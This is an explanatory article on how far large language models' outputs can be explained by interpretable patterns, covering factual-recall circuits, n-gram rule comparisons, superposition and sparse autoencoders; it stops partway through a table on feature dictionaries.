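# Interpretability of very large neural networks: how far their decisions reduce to understandable patterns in data

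## What does it mean to explain a model's decision by a pattern?

Interpretability is the field that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs and tries to describe what they do in terms a person can follow. A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through long sequences of multiplication, addition and simple non-linear steps. The multipliers and added constants are its parameters. Their values are set by training, not by a programmer. Training adjusts them a little at a time, over a huge number of examples, until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. A language model is a neural network trained in this way to predict how a text continues. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but not the capabilities that come out of it, and that they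 almost never understand the mechanisms underneath. So when a model with tens of billions of parameters produces a surprising answer, developers have no written rules to consult. Whether people can write such rules afterwards depends partly on what they accept as an explanation.

### From a text to a probability for the next token

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. Take the prompt "The capital of France is". The model first cuts it into tokens, which are words or parts of words; suppose that each of the five words is one token. For every token the model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers. The five vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention heads move information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can take up something from "France". Its feed-forward part, often called the MLP,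 then works on each position separately. Both add their results to the vector that is already there. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the step as

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector at position i after layer l, a is what attention adds and f is what the feed-forward part adds. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

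A neuron is one computing unit inside the feed-forward part. It computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to get a single number. The neuron then adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. The activation of a neuron, or of a whole layer, is its value on a given input.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score for every token in its vocabulary. Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In this section, the model's decision is the token with the highest probability. To write a longer text, the model appends a token and runs again.

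Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a decision in terms of single neurons, so researchers also work with features. Rai and colleagues define a feature as a property of the input that a person can interpret and that the activations encode. In practice, a feature is usually a direction in the space of activations. For example, the vector at "France" might have a large component along a direction for countries and another along a direction for Europe. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network can store more features than it has neurons.

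### Where the pattern may lie

The training text may explain why the model outputs "Paris". In that text, "the capital of France is" presumably precedes "Paris" far more often than any other word, and the model's output follows that pattern. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, turns this idea into n-gram rules, which predict the next token by counting what came after the same, or partly the same, few tokens in training. This kind of explanation needs only the training text and the model's outputs, and treats the model's internals as a black box.

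Other explanations describe a part inside the model. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied how models recall capital cities, mainly in GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers. They put 15 countries into 15 sentence templates, which gave 225 prompts. To obscure which country a prompt named, they replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average over all the prompts, and measured how far the score of the right capital fell. Two heads in the late layers mattered most. Both attend mainly to the country's name and carry it to the last position. A feed-forward part then amplifies the name in the residual stream. For a prompt about France, the feed-forward part one layer later adds a component that points away from "France" and towards "Paris". Lv and colleagues liken this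 to a function, get_capital(X), with "France" as X.

Lv and colleagues describe how "Paris" gains probability in the late layers of GPT-2 small, but this doesn't fully explain the model's decisions, because the gain was often too small to make "Paris" its choice. The model gave the right capital a probability of only 5.53%, and it tended to continue with a safe word such as "not". The researchers found broadly the same steps in larger models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

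An explanation can also name particular training examples, such as an encyclopedia article or a school quiz. A count summarises the whole body of text, whereas naming examples implies that they caused the answer, and that the model would have answered differently if they had been missing from training. For a fact as common as the capital of France, probably no short list of examples would meet that condition, because the model could have learned the fact from thousands of other pages. A short list is more likely to meet it for an obscure fact. Finding the examples requires the training data, which most developers do not release. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released all of it for a model with 32 billion parameters, and they name tracing the model's reasoning back to its training data as one use. Access to the data makes it possible to search for relevant documents,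 but does not by itself show which of them had any effect.

These accounts of "Paris" can all be true. The word may be the most frequent continuation in the training text, the model may have learned it from a few thousand pages, and two attention heads and a feed-forward part may now produce it.

### Agreement, coverage, brevity and faithfulness

People can mean different things when they call an explanation good. One meaning is agreement, the share of cases in which a description gives the same output as the model, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss as fidelity in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Nguyen measures agreement by comparing top tokens. Apart from ties, a case counts as 1 if the description and the model rank the same token first, and as 0 otherwise. This ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 and "a" 0.1,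 while a rule gives "Paris" 0.4, "a" 0.3 and "the" 0.3. The top tokens agree, but Nguyen's stricter measure, half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, is (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.5, where 0 means the distributions are identical and 1 means they don't overlap.

Coverage is the share of a model's decisions, or of the computation behind one decision, that an explanation accounts for. The computation can be harder to cover. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identifies four separate mechanisms whose contributions add up when a model recalls a fact. If the fact were the capital of France, some attention heads would attend to "France" and raise the scores of words connected with the country, including irrelevant ones, while others would attend to "capital of" and raise the scores of many capitals. A researcher who found only one type of head would correctly explain only part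 of how the model reaches its answer.

An explanation needs to be brief because the complete list of parameters already describes the model perfectly, and nobody learns anything from reading it. Simplicity is nonetheless among the virtues that current methods often neglect, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which judges four interpretability methods by criteria from the philosophy of science.

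A faithful explanation names what caused the output. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. For example, a second program trained on human-written explanations could produce "Paris, because the French government sits there". Readers would accept this explanation, but the seat of government may have played no role in the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that strict faithfulness is impossible, because every explanation approximates the model and so loses information. They propose judging explanations by their degree of faithfulness instead, which may differ between tasks and inputs.

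An invented example shows how much the four standards can differ. Someone tests a model on 1,000 prompts, of which 100 ask for the capital of a country. The model answers all 100 correctly by retrieving the capital associated with the country's name. In 80 of the 100 countries, the capital is also the largest city.

| Description | Agreement | Coverage | Length | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
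| "It names the largest city", tested on all 100 countries | 80% | 10% of decisions | one sentence | no |
| The same sentence, tested only on the 80 countries | 100% | 8% of decisions | one sentence | no |
| A list of all 1,000 prompts and outputs | 100% | 100% of decisions | 1,000 entries | no, it gives no cause |
| "One attention head carries the country's name to the last position" | none, it predicts no token by itself | part of the computation in 10% of decisions | one sentence | yes |

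France is one of the 80 countries, so the largest-city rule gives the same answer as the model on "The capital of France is", as it does on 79 similar prompts, but it is wrong about why the model gives that answer. A prompt about Turkey would show the error, because the rule gives Istanbul and the model gives Ankara. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the work on faithfulness assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. That assumption can fail on a limited set of prompts, as the table's second row illustrates. Disagreement with the model does count against a description, but full agreement on a convenient sample is only weak evidence for it. How short a description is also depends on the reader. "It names the largest city" is enough for someone who knows the cities, but anyone else would need a table of 100 rows to apply it.

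### Describing afterwards and predicting in advance

The agreement scores in the table measure how well a description matches outputs the tester already has. Nguyen distinguishes describing a model's decisions from explaining them. Describing them means finding an available rule for each case, after the fact, that approximates what the model did, while explaining them requires reasons that let us predict which rule will apply and when. Nguyen claims only that the n-gram rules describe the model's decisions.

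A rule can seem to match a model's decisions much more often if the researcher picks it after seeing the output rather than before. Suppose ten rules each match the model's top token in 30% of cases, independently of one another. The chance that at least one matches is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%, so a researcher who picks the rule that fits each output can report 97% agreement. Picking a rule in advance, without knowing when each one applies, gives only 30%. Real rules overlap, so the gap will usually be smaller, but any large set of rules will produce some gap.

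*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment with prompts that first state a false capital, for example that the capital of Poland is London, and then ask for the capital of Poland. Across 62,992 pairs of country and city, the models produced either the capital learned in training (Warsaw) or the city in the prompt (London) at least 80% of the time. "The model names the capital it learned in training" fully describes what happens after "The capital of France is", but it doesn't predict which city the model will name when the prompt states a false one. Predicting that requires knowing when the prompt outweighs what training stored in the parameters.

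Sharkey and colleagues say that a person understands a network's decision-making if knowing its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. Few explanations of large models come close to allowing prediction on arbitrary inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a less demanding test, forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation but not the model, and have to predict what the model will do. Much depends on which input is chosen. If an explanation was written for a prompt about France, it may give away the answer "Paris", so a prompt about Turkey tests it better.

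### The sizes at stake

Apertus 70B, a language model from a group of Swiss universities, is a useful reference point because its developers have published its design and the means to reconstruct its training data. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives these dimensions, and the totals for heads and neurons are calculated from them by multiplication.

| Quantity | Apertus 70B |
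|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion |
| Layers | 80 |
| Numbers in the residual stream at each position | 8,192 |
| Attention heads | 64 per layer, 5,120 in all |
| Neurons | 43,008 per layer, 3,440,640 in all |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion, from 1,811 languages |

GPT-2 small, where Lv and colleagues picked out their two heads, has 144 heads. The number of parameters does not determine the number of neurons. Like Apertus, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 numbers, but it has 28,672 neurons per layer, a third fewer than Apertus.

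Every neuron takes a value at every position, so the five tokens of "The capital of France is" produce about 17 million neuron activations in Apertus before the model outputs a word. Spending one minute on each neuron, without looking at any particular prompt, would take a person about 57,000 hours, or nearly thirty years of full-time work. Reading the training text nonstop at five tokens a second would take about 95,000 years. At this size, people can inspect samples themselves but must leave the rest of the searching, counting and describing to programs.

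## How much of a model's output follows simple statistics of its training text?

A program can easily find every place in the training text where a few given tokens occur and count what came next. Engineers predicted text this way long before large neural networks existed, and called the method an n-gram model, after the sequences of n tokens that it counts. A unigram model uses only how common each token is, a bigram model predicts from the previous token, and a trigram model predicts from the previous two. A transformer contains no table of counts and can use thousands of tokens at once, so its outputs need not resemble those of any n-gram model. Nguyen measured how often a transformer's outputs do resemble them.

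### Rules made by counting

An n-gram rule starts from a pattern of tokens and gives every possible next token t the probability

R(t) = count(pattern followed by t) / count(pattern followed by any token)

where both counts come from the training text. To make patterns out of a given context, Nguyen treats each token in one of three ways: keep it, drop it, or allow any token in its place. Dropping a token closes the gap, so that its neighbours now stand side by side. Allowing any token leaves a gap of exactly one. The three operations loosely imitate attention, which may use a token, ignore it, or treat it as interchangeable with similar ones.

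In an invented example, a model given the context "the tired dog" assigns a probability of 50% to "slept", 20% to "barked", 10% to "ran" and 20% to all other tokens together. The table shows what four rules predict from an invented training text. Its last column gives each rule's distance from the model's probabilities, again as half the sum of the absolute differences, with the other tokens counted as one.

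| Pattern | Occurrences | slept | barked | ran | other | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tired dog (keep all three) | 20 | 12 (60%) | 3 (15%) | 2 (10%) | 3 (15%) | 0.10 |
| the dog (drop "tired") | 4,000 | 200 (5%) | 1,000 (25%) | 800 (20%) | 2,000 (50%) | 0.45 |
| the [any] dog | 1,500 | 150 (10%) | 300 (20%) | 450 (30%) | 600 (40%) | 0.40 |
| dog (drop the first two) | 10,000 | 600 (6%) | 1,800 (18%) | 2,000 (20%) | 5,600 (56%) | 0.46 |

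The first rule fits best, although it rests on only 20 occurrences. Dropping "tired" gives 200 times as many cases but removes the reason to expect sleep. If the training text had never contained "the tired dog", the first rule would have no occurrences to draw on, and only the other three could be used. The looser patterns matter because new text constantly contains phrases that the training text lacks. With up to seven tokens of context, the three operations yield 378 distinct rules.

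### How often the best rule matches the model

Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, 480 million tokens of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and tested about 22,000 of its predictions on 100 stories outside the training set. For each prediction, a program applied a set of rules based on simple statistics of the training text and picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. The rule and the model ranked the same token first in 79% of cases. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 4.4 billion tokens of Wikipedia, the figure was 68%.

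The best rule matched the model more often than the model matched the text, so some of their agreement was on wrong guesses. The TinyStories model ranked the actual next token first in 69.6% of cases, and the Wikipedia model did so in 54.9%. In one story the words "Roxy loved to" continue with "climb", but the model and its best rule both put "play" first. The rule's pattern is a full stop, any token, then "loved to", so it counts what characters in these stories generally love to do. In the next sentence, "She" is followed by "climbed", which the rule predicts correctly, but the model ranks "would" first.

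| Rules with up to seven tokens of context | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best of all 378 rules | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Best rule that only keeps or drops tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| Best unbroken run of the latest tokens | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| Longest unbroken run found in the training text, fixed in advance | 56.7% | 43.9% |

For these figures, the "closest" rule is the one with the smallest maximum difference in probability for any single token. Choosing by half-sum distance instead lowers the top row slightly, to 78.0% and 65.0%. The best rule's half-sum distance then averages 0.27 on TinyStories and 0.39 on Wikipedia. So on Wikipedia, even the best rule misplaces almost two fifths of the probability on average, which top-token agreement does not measure.

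### Picking the rule afterwards

The program picks each rule after seeing the model's output, so the 79% and 68% measure how well the rules describe that output, not how well they would predict it. The last two rows of the table give an idea of how much choosing afterwards raises agreement. Both use only unbroken runs of the most recent tokens. In one, the program picks the run length that best fits the model's output, and in the other it always takes the longest run, up to seven tokens, that appears in the training text. Agreement differs by 8.5 percentage points on TinyStories and 8.8 on Wikipedia, entirely because of when the length is chosen. The best of all the rules adds another 14 or 15 points over the best unbroken run. Part of that gain must come from richer patterns and part from having 378 candidates instead of eight, but the figures don't show how much comes from each.

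A set with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving its token a probability of 100%, would always contain a rule that matches the model's top choice, so perfect agreement would mean nothing. But such rules would be far from the model's probabilities whenever the model gives two continuations about equal probability. Nguyen was aware of this problem and therefore also reports the distance between the rules' probabilities and the model's. On TinyStories, the average distance to the best rule falls from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, which is decent evidence that the rules capture more than the top token. Choosing the rule after seeing the model's prediction still gives an advantage, because adding rules to a set can never increase the distance to the closest one. Some of Nguyen's rules also come close to giving one token 100% regardless of the data, since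 a pattern that occurs only once in training gives all the probability to a single token. In one of the example stories, the best unbroken run, ", and hills. One day", occurs exactly once.

Nguyen leaves open how the context determines which rule applies, as a question for future work. Until that is known, the fixed rule's figures, 57% and 44%, are the fairest measure of how well the rules predict the model's output.

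### One rule without a length limit

Seven tokens is a short context, and 4.4 billion tokens is a small training text by current standards. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed both limits. Its rule finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the text collection, then counts what follows it. If the last 15 tokens occur somewhere and the last 16 do not, the rule uses 15, so nobody has to choose a length afterwards.

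Liu and colleagues store a list of every position in a text collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a sequence are next to each other in this list, so a program can count them by finding the first and the last. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. Storing all the counts in advance would be impractical, since a table of five-token sequences alone would take 28 terabytes for a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens.

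The first test applied the rule to text written by people, using 360 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of English text, with documents that overlapped heavily with the test removed. The rule gave the actual next token a probability above 50% in 47% of cases, compared with 29% for a rule limited to five-token sequences. When the prompt's last 15 tokens or more occurred in the collection, the rule's figure rose above 75%. Much of its success came on tokens that the preceding text largely determined, such as those completing long words ("hippopotamus"), common phrases, and names that had already begun ("Trinity College" after "Tr"). It did poorly on the first token of a name, which required factual knowledge.

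The researchers then gave language models the first 50 tokens of documents and let them continue, always using the token that the model ranked first, so that agreement with the resulting text meant agreement with the model's decisions. For models of up to 70 billion parameters, agreement was similar to that for human text and roughly in line with the result for Nguyen's fixed rule. The 70-billion-parameter model is the largest for which any work in this section offers such a comparison. The test may make the rule look somewhat better than it is, because text made only of top choices tends to be less varied than human writing and to repeat longer stretches of the training text.

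### Stable predictions fit rules best

To find out which predictions the rules describe well, Nguyen trained the TinyStories model five times on the same stories, in a different order each time. Nguyen then compared the five models on about 6,000 seven-token contexts, some very common and some unique. The smaller the average distance between the five models' probabilities, the more stable the prediction.

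As expected, very common contexts had a rule close to the models' predictions, because training pushes a model's probabilities towards the observed frequencies, and pushes harder the more often a context occurs. But Nguyen found that frequency was not the best guide to whether a rule would fit. Many rare contexts also had a close rule, and they tended to be those on which the five runs agreed. For example, a context ending in "the tired purple dog" might occur only once in training. If all five models fall back on what usually follows "dog", they agree, and a short rule describes them all. If each has picked up something different from the order in which it saw the stories, they disagree, and by definition no single rule can be close to all five. The finding is that when the runs agree, some rule usually fits.

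Nguyen suggests treating the unstable predictions as noise, in which case the rules would cover most of the predictions that need explaining. That may be right for children's stories, but checking it on a very large model would require training the model several times, which few can afford. Even Pythia, a family of models that researchers built for studying training, has ten runs for each size up to 410 million parameters but only one for each larger size.

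### Simple statistics come first

The rules also show the order in which a model learns. Early in training, the TinyStories model moves closer to rules of every length. Later it moves away from rules that use four or fewer tokens of context but keeps approaching those that use six or seven. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) found the beginning of this sequence in earlier models, which first followed word frequencies, then bigram probabilities, and then made more nuanced predictions.

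Training for too long can make a model worse at reproducing the short-range statistics of its training text. Nguyen trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on TinyStories for ten passes. As its predictions on new stories got worse, so did its predictions on the training stories when it was given only the last few tokens of context. Memorising long passages seems to have made it worse at predicting what usually follows a short phrase. A developer could use the decline on training stories as a warning sign of overfitting, without needing separate test text.

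Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, followed the same development in far more models. They analysed 1,418 copies saved at different points in training, from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, reproductions of GPT-2, and smaller models they trained themselves. Some of these used the Mamba or RWKV design instead of the transformer. In all of them, the resemblance to unigram probabilities peaked first, then to bigrams, then trigrams, up to sequences of five words. This consistency suggests that the order comes from the task of predicting text and not from the transformer design.

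### A single formula for every word

The same study asked how much of a model's behaviour three simple quantities account for together. Its formula can be written as

log P(word) ≈ b₀ + b₁ · log(frequency) + b₂ · log(5-gram probability) + b₃ · similarity

A word's 5-gram probability depends on the four words before it. The similarity compares a vector for the word with the average vector of the words in its context, so "stethoscope" scores high in a sentence about doctors. Michaelov and colleagues fitted the four weights separately for each saved model, using about 78,000 words, each from a different web sentence. None of these sentences occurred in the training texts. They then computed R², the share of the variance in the model's log-probabilities that the formula accounts for.

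R² peaked at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, which is the basis for the abstract's figure of up to 98% of the variance. The peak comes early in training, when the models depend most on word frequency and before they start to do well on standard benchmarks. The fit then drops sharply, most of all for the largest models, though R² never falls below 0.5 after the first few dozen training steps (128 for the smallest model). For a large, fully trained model, a figure closer to half of the variance is more accurate than 98%.

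Suppose a model's natural log-probabilities have a standard deviation of 3 across the test words. If a formula predicts them with an R² of 0.98, its typical error is 3 × √0.02, or about 0.4, so its estimate of the model's probability is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. With an R² of 0.5, the typical error is about 2.1, or a factor of about 8.

In one respect this is a harder test than Nguyen's. The formula uses the same weights for every word, and it fits words that played no part in setting the weights almost equally well, so nobody picks an explanation after seeing the answer. In other respects it is easier:

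- The formula estimates the probability of one given word, the one that actually came next. It doesn't have to say which word the model ranks first, and it earns much of its score by registering that "of" is more common than "walrus".
- The test sentences contain no capital letters after the first word, and every test word is a single token. That excludes nearly all names, and with them questions such as the capital of France.
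- Each context is the beginning of a single sentence. Nothing in the test depends on an earlier paragraph or on instructions.

The fit also hardly changes when the word counts come from a different text collection than the one the model trained on. The formula evidently reflects statistics common to any large body of English, so its fit is weak evidence about what a model learned from its own training text.

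### Larger models rely less on short patterns

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, recount that the Pythia models' predictions most closely resemble bigram and trigram probabilities at around step 1,000 of 143,000, when a model has read about 2 billion of its 300 billion training tokens. The resemblance then declines, and Michaelov and colleagues found that it declines further in larger models. Small models stay closer to word frequency, while five-word sequences matter more in large ones.

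Two other studies from 2026 also found weaker correlations with simple statistics, one in larger models and the other late in training. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, gave Pythia models 3,085 unfinished sentences and compared the models' ranking of possible next words with a ranking by 5-gram counts. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the model with 70 million parameters and 0.44 for the one with 2.8 billion. For the sentence "He hated bees and feared encountering a", the third choice of a 160-million-parameter model was "new", which often follows "a" whatever the subject. The 2.8-billion-parameter model had no such word among its top five, which included "swarm", "colony" and what look like the first pieces of "hive" and "wasp". Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the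 Predictive Power of LM Surprisal in Reading Chinese*, trained Chinese models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. By the end of training, the largest model's correlation with trigram statistics had fallen by 0.19 to 0.32 from its maximum, depending on the test text. Both studies took their counts from Wikipedia rather than the models' full training text, so the exact values are less reliable than the trends.

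Adding short patterns to a model helps large models less than small ones, as we would expect if large models need such patterns less. Liu and colleagues mixed the probabilities from their longest-match rule into those of neural models and measured how much of the remaining gap to perfect prediction this closed. Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, built trainable tables of bigrams and trigrams into small transformers and calculated how much larger a plain model would have to be to match them.

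| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with 5-gram counts (Jacobs and Grobol) | 0.57 (70M) | 0.44 (2.8B) |
| Gap closed by the longest-match rule, GPT-Neo and GPT-J (Liu and colleagues) | 22% (125M) | 10% (6.7B) |
| Gap closed by the longest-match rule, Llama 2 (Liu and colleagues) | 14% (7B) | 11% (70B) |
| Size of the equivalent plain model (Kocur) | 1.34 times (16M) | 1.16 times (349M) |
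| Agreement with the best rule, one token of context, Wikipedia (Nguyen) | 25.9% (160M) | 24.3% (1.4B) |
| Agreement with the best rule, up to seven tokens, Wikipedia (Nguyen) | 67.8% (160M) | 67.7% (1.4B) |

The last row seems to contradict the others. Nguyen's models improved considerably between 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters, yet the best of the 378 rules described their top choices equally well. The row above it suggests why. Agreement with the shortest rules slips as the models grow, but the best rule can then be one that uses a longer pattern. The top choice is also a coarse measure, because it can stay the same while the probabilities of lower-ranked choices change. Liu and colleagues found that agreement with the longest match rises slightly with model size, which they attribute to larger models memorising more of their training text. Larger models therefore seem to follow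 short patterns less closely, but long ones just as closely or more so.

Researchers don't know how far this continues. The correlation studies cover models only up to 12 billion parameters, and developers of the strongest models don't publish the training text needed for such counts. Those developers also train their models further on conversations and tasks, which changes the outputs in ways that counts from web text can't capture.

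### Patterns that exist only in the prompt

All these rules are based on counts from the training text, so they miss whatever a model learns from the prompt. Nguyen explicitly sets this kind of learning aside. Such learning matters most when people give a model instructions, examples or documents that it has never seen.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) uses invented languages to test whether models go beyond simple statistics of their training text. A prompt might state that the verb comes last and that the ending "-qw" marks the past tense, then ask for a translation. The study used the infini-gram tool to find the longest match for each prompt in eight training collections. In most cases, no part of the correct answer ranked first among the continuations in any of the eight. A model that answers correctly in those cases must be doing something other than continuing the longest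 match, although the lookup can't show what.

The ability to learn from the prompt also seems to develop late in training. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) describes a test in which Pythia models are given artificial text that follows only bigram statistics. If a model's predictions improve over the course of the text, the model is adapting to the earlier part of it. The 12-billion-parameter model's predictions improved in this way only after step 8,000, long after they had most closely resembled those of bigram and trigram models.

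Nguyen doubts that rules over individual tokens can explain how a model writes, for example, a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. Richer rules might count categories of words instead, so that "the tired dog" and "an exhausted puppy" would match the same pattern. Nobody has written down such a set of categories for a large model, and Nguyen leaves open whether a compact one exists.

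## What are learned features, and how much do they explain?

If a model treats "the tired dog" and "an exhausted puppy" alike, something inside it should take similar values on both phrases. Researchers first looked for such values in single neurons, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. It also cites a neuron in an image model that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A high value on such a neuron doesn't reveal which of its triggers was present.

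### Describing neurons automatically

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe neurons. As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the first step in *Automated Interpretability*, an "explainer" model receives passages of text and the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. A language model then uses the description to predict the activation at each token in new passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall together exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

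The score depends on which passages the test happens to include. Suppose the description is "mentions of coffee", but the neuron really responds to the letters "coff":

| Word | Real activation | Predicted from "mentions of coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| coffee | 10 | 10 |
| tea | 0 | 0 |
| table | 0 | 0 |
| coffin | 10 | 0 |

On the first three words the correlation is a perfect 1. With "coffin" it drops to 0.58.

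Bills and colleagues ran the procedure on all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. OpenAI reported that over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, about one neuron in 300, and that the vast majority scored poorly. It called most of the well-described neurons "not very interesting". Even the high scores may overstate how accurate the descriptions are. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether neurons activate on all the texts that fit their description and on no others, and found high error rates even among the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in.

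These low scores reflect the method as well as the neurons. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and a short sentence can't capture a neuron that has many triggers or tracks a concept people have no word for. In 2023 the scores still strengthened the case for looking for other units, though some researchers returned to single neurons in 2026 with better methods.

### Three features in two dimensions

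Superposition would explain why so many neurons are polysemantic. Take a layer with only two neurons, so that its activations are points in a plane, and suppose the model needs to keep track of three features. It can give each feature a direction, 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The activation vector is the sum of the directions of the active features. A later layer can read a feature back by multiplying each number in the vector by the matching number in that feature's direction, adding up the products, and replacing a negative result with zero.

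| Active features | Activation vector | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly. If two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and if all three are active, they cancel out, so the arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together. Each feature is easy to read along its own direction, but both neurons are polysemantic, since the first changes with all three features and the second with two of them.

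Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so they have room for many directions that are almost perpendicular and interfere far less than these three. Anthropic's researchers tested the idea on a tiny network with 30 neurons and 400 features to store. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a lay account of that work, explains that the network stored one feature per neuron and dropped the other 370 when all the features occurred at once, but that superposition appeared when the features became rare.

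Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and it isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must handle four equally common situations, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even without superposition. This is partly why the researchers gave up trying to train models without superposition and looked for a way to separate the features of ordinary models after training.

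### How a sparse autoencoder works

Bricken and colleagues and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, independently settled on the same tool. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long list, the dictionary. Its encoder computes how active each feature is:

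fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original vector from the feature activations:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The vectors d₁ to dₙ are the dictionary, and n is usually much larger than the number of dimensions in x. Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over billions of activation vectors:

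loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₙ‖dₙ‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Multiplying each activation by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖, prevents the autoencoder from reducing the penalty by using tiny activations and very long directions.

The two terms conflict even when the dictionary is perfect. Suppose x is exactly one feature with strength 1, its direction has length 1, and λ is 0.2. Setting f to 1 gives no error and a penalty of 0.2. Setting it to 0.9 gives an error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19, so training favors 0.9 even though it is less accurate. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoid having to tune this penalty by directly limiting how many features can be active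 at once.

This training uses no human concepts. People or language models describe the features afterwards, using the procedure that Bills and colleagues applied to neurons.

### From one layer to production models

Bricken and colleagues started with a transformer with a single layer and 512 neurons, which they called the simplest language model "we profoundly don't understand". They concentrated on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of these responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The neuron that most resembles it responds to a mixture of non-English languages, as we would expect if the model stores several languages in superposition.

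To compare features with neurons more broadly, one of the researchers rated the interpretability of both without knowing which was which. The ratings covered 412 ranges of activation, including weak ones, because a polysemantic neuron can look consistent to someone who sees only its strongest examples. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater couldn't form a guess. The median range for features scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. A single rater from the team itself is weak evidence, but an automatic test also favored features. Given only a description of a feature or neuron, the language model Claude judged which tokens it makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

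*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model whose size Anthropic doesn't publish. A month later, Gao and colleagues presented a dictionary for GPT-4, built from 40 billion tokens.

| Model | Features in the dictionary | Features that were ever active in a large sample |
|---|---|---|
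| One-layer transformer (2023) | 4,096 | 3,928 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (2024) | 1.0 million | about 1.0 million |
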